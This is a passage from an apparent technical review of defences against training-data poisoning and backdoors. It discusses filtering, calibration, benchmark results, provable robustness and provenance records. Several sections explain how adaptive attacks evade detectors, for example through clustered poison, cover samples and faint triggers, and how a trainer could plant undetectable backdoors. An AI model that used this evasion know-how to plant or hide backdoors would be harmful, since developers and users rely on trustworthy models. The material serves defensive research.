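Keeping the input assumes that nothing is wrong with it. That is reasonable for an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "cat", but not for a photograph with a trigger, because an attacker can plant a backdoor through unlabelled images too.

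Correcting the label can turn a poisoned sample into a useful one. If the defender changes the label of a dog image with a trigger patch from "airplane" to "dog", training on the image teaches the model that the patch doesn't change the class. The new label can't come from a proxy that has learnt the backdoor, because it would predict "airplane" again. Relabelling doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, where the labels are already correct.

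Down-weighting limits the damage from false positives. If the defender gives every flagged sample a tenth of its normal weight, the 53,946 clean samples flagged in the earlier example still contribute to training. But the 984 flagged poisoned samples together have about the weight of 98 ordinary ones, and the 16 that the filter missed keep their full weight.

The defender could also have people review the flagged samples. At ten seconds each, all 54,930 would take about 153 hours. Human review could work well for wrong labels. George and colleagues found that correcting the labels of the 10% least trusted samples gave better models on most datasets than correcting a random 10%. Review is much less reliable for faint triggers, which professional annotators mostly missed in the experiments that *SAGE* cites.

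### Comparing a filter with random removal

A filter that deletes samples also shrinks the training set, which may change the model's results regardless of which samples are removed. A fair test therefore trains another model after removing the same number of samples at random. In the SafeTulu experiment, random removal alone accounted for part of the improvement on the larger Llama model.

George and colleagues included this control in their benchmark. For a few detectors, filtering was no better than random removal or no filtering, even with a clean validation set. They suspect that more careful tuning would have helped some of these detectors.

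They also trained models on exactly the correctly labelled samples, which shows how well a perfect filter would do. These models consistently beat those trained on all the data, despite having fewer samples. Mislabelled samples therefore do enough harm to be worth removing, but it is hard to find them without also discarding too many correctly labelled ones.

A detector's ability to rank wrong labels, measured by AUROC, was only mildly correlated with the quality of the model trained on the filtered data, probably because some samples are much more valuable than others. When George and colleagues replaced the faulty rules with random label changes, filtering usually worked better, but how well it worked on random errors showed no clear relation to how well it worked on the rules' errors. Tests on randomly flipped labels, which are common because they are easy to create, may therefore be a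 poor guide to a filter's value on real data.

### Rare samples and minority classes

Losing 5.4% of the clean data affects some classes more than others. George and colleagues found that detectors usually removed a larger share of the less common classes, which made unbalanced datasets more unbalanced. Rare classes are harder for a model to learn, so their correct labels look doubtful.

Sometimes there isn't enough data to tell whether a label is wrong. If a sample has many neighbours and nearly all of them have a different label, its own label is probably wrong. If it has only two or three neighbours, the same disagreement could also mean that the sample lies near a boundary between classes or is a rare case that the model needs to learn.

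A correct label can also be improbable. George and colleagues count a sample as mislabelled if the true probability of its label, given the input, is below a chosen threshold. Suppose 99 of 100 patients with identical test results recover and one does not. With a threshold of 5%, that one patient's record would count as mislabelled, even though the label "did not recover" is true. The researchers acknowledge that this definition works poorly for some purposes, especially when accuracy on underrepresented groups matters most.

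Removing the same share of samples from each class made no consistent difference in the benchmark, though it would seem to solve part of the problem. A more promising remedy is to correct the model's probabilities before using them to score samples. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that labels given a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) calibrate a model's probabilities using a separate set of samples.

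Suppose the model gives a correct label in a rare class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong label in a common class a probability of 0.6. A filter that removes the lowest probabilities first would remove the correct label first. If 90% of the samples given a probability of 0.4 for the rare class belong to it, calibration raises the 0.4 to 0.9. If only 30% of the samples given a probability of 0.6 for the common class belong to it, calibration lowers the 0.6 to 0.3, and the filter removes the wrong label first.

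Chibane and colleagues show this effect on an artificial dataset in which one class has 90% of the points, the other has 10%, and each has five wrong labels. The ten least trusted points all came from the smaller class without calibration, but came from both classes with it. On the 19 datasets from the earlier benchmark, calibration significantly improved the models trained on the filtered data. Calibration takes very little computation compared with training, so it is easy to add to detectors that use a model's confidence. Neither this study nor the benchmark tested poisoned data.

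### What published tests leave out

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 tested backdoor defences. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the review is inconsistent about whether these papers also used other datasets. Only about 20% used the full ImageNet. Most tested visible triggers with changed labels, and few included clean-label attacks. Only about 5% reported the defence's running time. Many didn't report results on unpoisoned data, although most defenders will be using the method on such data.

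Fewer than 5% of the papers proposed defences that act before training, so methods for filtering data have had less of this scrutiny than methods for repairing a finished model. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, keeping each defence's default settings. The table shows average results on CIFAR-100 for three methods that try to separate poisoned from clean training samples.

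| Method | Accuracy with no poison | Accuracy with 1% poisoned | Attack success with 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility clustering | 69.2% | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the first two methods left the backdoor working most of the time. Meta-Sift weakened the attack but ruined the model's accuracy, even when the training data contained no poison. On ImageNet, however, Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked well, with an accuracy of about 71% and an attack success rate below 1%.

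Default settings probably understate what some of these methods can do, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge, but a defender with unfamiliar data and no known trigger has little information for tuning them. When Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times on CIFAR-100, accuracy mostly stayed stable, but the attack success rate varied widely from run to run for more than half of the defences. A single run could therefore give a misleading picture of whether a filter works.

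## Adaptive attackers and the limits of detection

In most of these tests, the attacker did not know which filter the poison would face. An adaptive attacker does know, and there is a simple argument that such an attacker will eventually evade any fixed detector. Every detector relies on some property that poisoned samples have and clean ones lack, such as a prediction that survives noise or a caption that doesn't fit its image. An attacker who knows the property can make poisoned samples without it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) argue in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that an attacker can craft images to minimise any measure of anomaly a defender uses to filter them.

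The argument holds only if an attacker can remove the property and still have a working attack. Researchers have tested this by building attacks against particular filters.

### Attacks built to pass a filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests attacks on linear classifiers that sort emails or film reviews into two classes. The defender used one of five common filters, which remove, for example, samples that have a high loss or lie far from their class average or their neighbours. These filters stopped all the older attacks tested but not the paper's new ones, which added 3% poisoned data and raised the test error from 3% to 24% on emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

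Their attacks place poisoned samples close together. One of the filters scores each sample by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so a single sample far from the rest looks suspicious. If an attacker puts six samples in the same odd place, each has five neighbours at distance zero and all six look normal. Other filters, such as the one based on class averages, change little when a few samples are added. Against these, the attacker searches for the most harmful samples that stay within the filter's cut-off.

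Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would know all this, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold up even against one who does.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) did something similar for backdoors in deep networks. Its attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, add cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that detectors such as activation clustering no longer find a separate group of poisoned samples. Cover samples also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker puts faint, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and uses the full-strength trigger only on the trained model.

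The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, not counting cover samples. The three middle columns give the share of poisoned images that each detector removed.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Activation clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Picture blended in | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
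| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE caught nearly all the ordinary poison and almost none of the adaptive poison. However, it caught most of the poison from both attacks in the CIFAR-10 tests of Confusion Training, which Qi and Xie also led, so whether the attacks evade SPECTRE depends on the set-up. Confusion Training caught nearly all the poison from both attacks but failed against the clean-label attack Narcissus. The experiments therefore support the claim that each detector has an attack that beats it, but not that one attack beats every detector.

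Similar problems occur outside image classification. In malware detection, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences against poisoned program files, and none consistently removed the effect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, even when the defender knew how the attack worked. Most of its tests poisoned the whole fine-tuning set, and the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. An attacker who controls only a small part of a large dataset would therefore probably achieve much less.

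### What hiding costs the attacker

The main reply to the argument is that an attack needs some of its suspicious properties in order to work. Qi and colleagues' own results partly support this. As they added more cover samples to Adap-Blend, it became harder to detect but also less effective:

| Cover samples | Success without a defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
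| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Hiding from SPECTRE therefore lowered this attacker's success rate by about 12 points, which many attackers would accept. The attacker can't recover them by adding much more poison, because with 1,000 poisoned samples the network learnt a strong signal for the trigger and detection improved considerably. Even with 150, Qi and colleagues found that the poisoned and clean samples overlapped much more than usual but not completely when they fitted the best boundary between the two groups. Fitting that boundary required the true list of poisoned samples, which a defender doesn't have.

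TraceGuard's tests on captioned images also had mixed results. Hiding the poison ruined one backdoor but left another working. A defence against adaptive attackers therefore needs to rely on a property that they provably can't remove.

### A proof that uses adversarial training

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found such a property for attacks with wrong labels. If a patched dog has the label "airplane", that label conflicts with what the clean dogs teach about patched dogs, provided that the defender already knows a patch shouldn't change the class. Their result rests on these assumptions:

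- There are two classes, and each makes up at least 2% of the clean data.
- Some classifier that the defender could learn gives every clean input its correct label.
- The trigger doesn't change an input's true class, and every poisoned sample has the wrong label.
- The defender knows the set of changes from which the attacker chose the trigger, such as all changes below a certain size, but not which one the attacker chose.
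- The defender can find the classifier with the lowest robust loss on the training set.
- There is enough data for the robust loss on the training set to be a good guide to the robust loss on new data.

The robust loss is the share of samples that the classifier gets wrong under the worst allowed change:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{T\in F}\;\mathbf 1\big[h(T(x))\neq y\big].$$

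Here $h$ is the classifier, $S$ the training set and $F$ the known set of changes, which includes making no change.

Suppose a training set has 475 clean dogs, 475 clean airplanes and 50 patched dogs labelled "airplane". A classifier that has learnt the backdoor fits all 1,000 labels, so its training error is zero. But adding the patch to any of the 475 clean dogs changes the classifier's prediction, so its robust loss is at least 47.5%. The true classifier ignores the patch and gets only the 50 poisoned samples wrong, so its robust loss is 5%. Minimising the robust loss therefore favours the true classifier, whereas ordinary training favours the backdoored one.

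Manoj and Blum prove that the defender then succeeds in one of two ways. If the lowest robust loss is small, it will also be small on new data, so the classifier resists the backdoor trigger. If the loss is large, the defender can reject the training set as corrupted, because the true classifier would have a robust loss of zero on clean data.

An experiment on MNIST used adversarial training to approximately minimise the robust loss. The attacker's trigger was a faint "X" in a corner of the image, meant to make the model classify other digits as zeros. The defender allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

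| Share poisoned | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training | Robust loss on training data, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 41% |

With adversarial training, the backdoor almost never worked. The ordinary training error rose by almost exactly the share of poisoned examples, which suggests that the network did not fit the poisoned labels, as the theory predicts. Results for the other nine target digits were similar.

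Manoj and Blum chose MNIST because a network can become fairly robust on it. On harder datasets, robust loss is high even without poison, so an increase would be harder to notice. A defender also has to know what robust loss to expect from clean data. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that without a clean validation set, the defender can't certify that the final model is robust. The smallest share of data they poisoned was 5%, far more than many attacks need. Their theorem doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because the labels in those attacks don't contradict anything, and it doesn't cover triggers outside the known set of changes.

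### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent under similar assumptions. If a filter keeps almost all of the clean samples and leaves a set on which some classifier has a low robust loss, then minimising the robust loss on that set produces a classifier that resists every trigger in $F$. This holds when up to a third of the original data is poisoned, and the filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned sample.

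Conversely, a method that learns a robust classifier from poisoned data can also be used to build a filter. Intuitively, a robust classifier still classifies a patched dog as a dog, so its disagreement with the label "airplane" shows which sample to delete. The proof loses a factor of two, so a method that tolerates 20% poison gives a filter for data with 10%. Both directions concern how much data the defender needs. They also hold for computing time if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers.

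A third result is that this kind of backdoor is possible only if the classifier has spare capacity, meaning that it can give arbitrary labels to some inputs that never occur naturally and still classify all the natural ones correctly. Suppose natural inputs have the form $(a,0)$ and the correct class depends on the sign of $a$. A linear classifier that gives each input $(a,b)$ the score $a+3b$ gets all the natural inputs right. If the trigger sets $b$ to 1, the score of an input with $a=-1$ rises from −1 to 2 and its predicted class changes. If natural inputs varied in both directions, the classifier would have no unused direction for a trigger.

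Deep networks can memorise random labels, so they probably have plenty of spare capacity. In Manoj and Blum's analysis, the number of poisoned samples that guarantees a successful attack doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. This fits the finding that about 250 documents were enough to poison language models of very different sizes.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

The theorem avoids the general argument against detection by assuming that the defender knows the possible triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that every defence needs some assumption of this kind. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model's prediction towards "cat". A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly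 labelled, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it.

Some features act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely. Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples, rather than a formal proof, that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from any other learnt feature without assuming something about the data or the attack.

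Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove an impossibility result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They treat detection as a game, much as *Pick your Poison* (2023) does. A coin flip determines whether the training data are clean or partly poisoned, and the detector has to identify which. The detector fails if it is wrong half the time, as a random guess would be.

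Even a detector that knows exactly how both clean and poisoned samples are distributed has an error rate of at least

$$\frac12-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\|P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{poison}}\|_{TV},$$

where $N$ is the number of training samples and $\gamma$ the share poisoned. With 25 poisoned samples and a distance of 0.01 between the distributions, the detector must be wrong at least 37.5% of the time. An attacker can therefore escape detection with a few samples that are distributed almost like clean ones, though such poison may not do much.

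The main theorem gives the defender an easier case, in which the distance is at least $1-\beta$ and $\beta$ can be small, so that the two distributions hardly overlap. The detector knows the clean distribution but not the attack. To keep its error rate below $\alpha$ for every possible pair of distributions, it needs roughly

$$N\ge\sqrt{\beta\,|X|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training samples, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. Black-and-white images of 8 × 8 pixels have $2^{64}$ possible values. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the detector would need about 545 million of these tiny images. For ordinary photographs the number is astronomically larger.

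This rules out a universal detector, one that works against any attack on any kind of data. As Pichler and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out detectors for particular attacks. Real photographs are also far more regular than the worst case in the proof. In both papers, the attacker controls only part of the data, and the defender trains the model normally.

### Looking for the strongest feature

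Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker can't easily avoid, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on samples with a feature when $k$ other training samples also have it, where a higher output means more confidence in the given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such sample:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

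For a backdoor to succeed, $g$ must be low without any poisoned samples and high with all of them, so the backdoor's strength must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's feature first.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack and measured how each training sample affected the predictions for every other sample. They then searched for groups of samples that strongly support one another. In eight tests with wrong-label and clean-label backdoors, they removed the most suspicious 10% of samples (20% in one test) and retrained the model. Accuracy on images with the trigger, which had ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%, rose to between 83.1% and 85.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defence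 called ISPL did slightly better in six of the tests but much worse in one of the other two.

The assumption also failed in one test where 5% of the data was poisoned. A random half of the training set already contained so many poisoned samples that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero and the AUROC was only 0.609. Using random subsets of 30% raised the AUROC to 0.993. A strong backdoor must have a measurable effect, but a defender can miss it by choosing the wrong subset size. Few developers could train 100,000 models to measure that effect.

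### Attackers who control the training

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a more powerful attacker, who trains the model for someone else. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

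Their first construction works with any model and uses digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The backdoored model behaves normally unless tiny changes to the input encode a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. A bank that can only submit applications and see the answers can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The construction doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from a bank that can inspect the model's code.

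Their second construction stays hidden even from a bank that sees the model's parameters and all the training data. It applies to certain simple models whose training begins with random numbers. The company uses the prescribed algorithm and honest data, but hides a pattern in the random numbers. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. A data filter can't help because none of the training samples is poisoned.

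Goldwasser and colleagues thought that attacks based on poisoned data probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable, although their results are often taken to show that poison can't be detected. Their reason was that methods like Spectral Signatures find such poison. This evidence is weaker now that Spectral Signatures has caught only 10% of the Adap-Patch images. Still, evading four detectors is much easier than evading every efficient algorithm, and Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data could make poisoned samples completely indistinguishable from clean ones.

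*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in one version of the second construction, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. The paper offers a new construction in which the owner's advantage is provably enormous.

Control over the model doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, though. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the attacker can change the model in any way, but the backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees one input at a time and must decide whether it contains the trigger. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples.

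### Training that tolerates poison

If detection is unreliable, a defender can try to make poison harmless without finding it. Geiping and colleagues do this by adapting adversarial training. A targeted attacker wants a model trained on the poisoned samples $x_p$ to give a chosen input $x_t$ the wrong label $y_t$:

$$\min_{x_p}\;L\big(f_{\theta(x_p)}(x_t),\,y_t\big),$$

where $\theta(x_p)$ are the parameters that result from training on data that include $x_p$. The defender runs this attack during training, on a small scale, and teaches the model to resist it. For each batch of training data, the defender does the following:

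1. Split the batch at random into stand-in poison and stand-in targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Slightly perturb the stand-in poison so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train the model on both parts with their original labels.

One advantage the defender has over a real attacker is being able to attack the actual model at its current stage of training, rather than having to prepare the poison on a substitute model. Geiping and colleagues therefore use five optimisation steps per batch, compared with 250 in the original attack, though even five make training much slower.

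This approach needs no suspicion score or threshold and discards no unusual clean samples. It also needs no trusted data, whereas the defences that *SAGE* reviews need 100 to 10,000 clean examples. The simulated attacker knows the model's architecture, the training procedure and the defence, so a real attacker who knows less should do worse. Geiping and colleagues report that their method withstands adaptive attacks and reduces accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training or differentially private training does.

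The defender still has to assume a limit on how far the attacker can change each sample. The method also trains against known attacks and may not protect against very different ones. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoors, although the work it cites for this dates from 2021 and 2022. Manoj and Blum's equivalence also suggests that tolerating poison may be no easier than filtering it.

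A different approach guarantees that a limited number of poisoned samples can't change a prediction, whatever they look like. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned sample can affect only one model. If 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "dog", an attacker would have to change at least 20 votes to prevent a majority, so 19 poisoned samples can't change the result. But each model trains on only 1% of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many useful features appear in only a few samples, so as the defender divides the data into more parts, accuracy falls long before the guarantee covers many poisoned samples.

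*Weaponizing Ground Truth* included such a vote among its six defences, but used only five models. Even a unanimous vote of five is guaranteed to withstand only two poisoned samples, so the poor result is weak evidence about how the method would perform with more models.

### Records of where data came from

Detection and robust training both depend on what poisoned samples look like or do. A provenance record instead shows where each sample came from, who handled it and whether anyone has changed it since. Making a poisoned sample look normal does not change its origin. Draganov and colleagues, whose attack got past every filter they tried, recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model.

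In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough note meant to invite feedback. It addresses attacks in which someone secretly makes an advanced AI system loyal to them. The attacker might be a foreign government, a company employee or another AI system. Under the note's preferred plan, companies would stop anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audit trained models, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. The record, which is central to the plan, would prevent an attacker from slipping in data that no filter had seen. If an audit later found a problem, investigators could check exactly what the model was trained on.

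Such a record would also help with web data. An attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the images on it, but a digital fingerprint taken when the dataset was compiled would show that they had changed. It wouldn't help if the images were poisoned from the start, because a record can prove that a sample came from a particular photographer and is unaltered, but not that the photographer is honest. It is most useful when a developer can do without sources it doesn't trust, which is easier for a small fine-tuning set than for text scraped from millions of websites.

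A perfect data record would also fail to expose the loan company in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, because the company does not tamper with the data. The bank would need proof that the company had trained the model correctly and used properly random numbers. Cryptographic methods can provide this proof, but they take considerably more computation than the training itself. They are also better suited to a company that only supplies computing power than to one that designs the training.

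### Attack contests and secret filters

Forethought proposes testing defences through contests between a red team, which tries to poison a model, and a blue team, which tries to stop it. The blue team sets up the best current filters and audits, then leaves them unchanged while the red team attacks. If the red team fails, it gets more power, which might mean adding large amounts of data, testing its poison repeatedly against the blue team's methods, or inspecting the model midway through training. Once an attack works, the red team stops changing it and the blue team tries to improve its defence. If the blue team can't reliably win, the organisers add a security measure and see whether that is enough.

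The contest directly tests the argument that a good enough attacker always wins, by measuring how much access an attacker needs to beat a filter. Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage when all training data are tracked and a much weaker one otherwise, but it gives no experimental results.

A company could keep the details of its filter secret, even from most of its staff. Forethought suggests this if contests show that attackers win mainly by testing their poison against the filter. Qi and colleagues' attacks are a reason to think secrecy could help, since they target the specific assumption that poisoned samples form a separate group.

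The main objection to secrecy is that it also prevents outside testing. Many filters performed well in the papers that introduced them but badly when Abad and colleagues tested them independently. Koh and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security, and fewer people look for weaknesses in a filter that a company keeps secret.

Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. Forethought's list of possible attackers includes employees, who might know how the filter works, and outsiders may be able to evade it without knowing. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies attacks on models that predict numbers, where the attacker knows the model and the training data but not the defence. The same general attack, designed to keep the risk of detection low, got past several defences. The paper acknowledges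 that an attack tailored to a known defence could do more damage, so secrecy probably still has some value.

A company could avoid part of this conflict by publishing its general method and keeping secret only the threshold, the trusted samples and the exact combination of detectors. It could also let outside researchers attack the complete system under a confidentiality agreement. Forethought's contests already allow the red team to test its attacks against the blue team's methods, so outsiders could serve as the red team.
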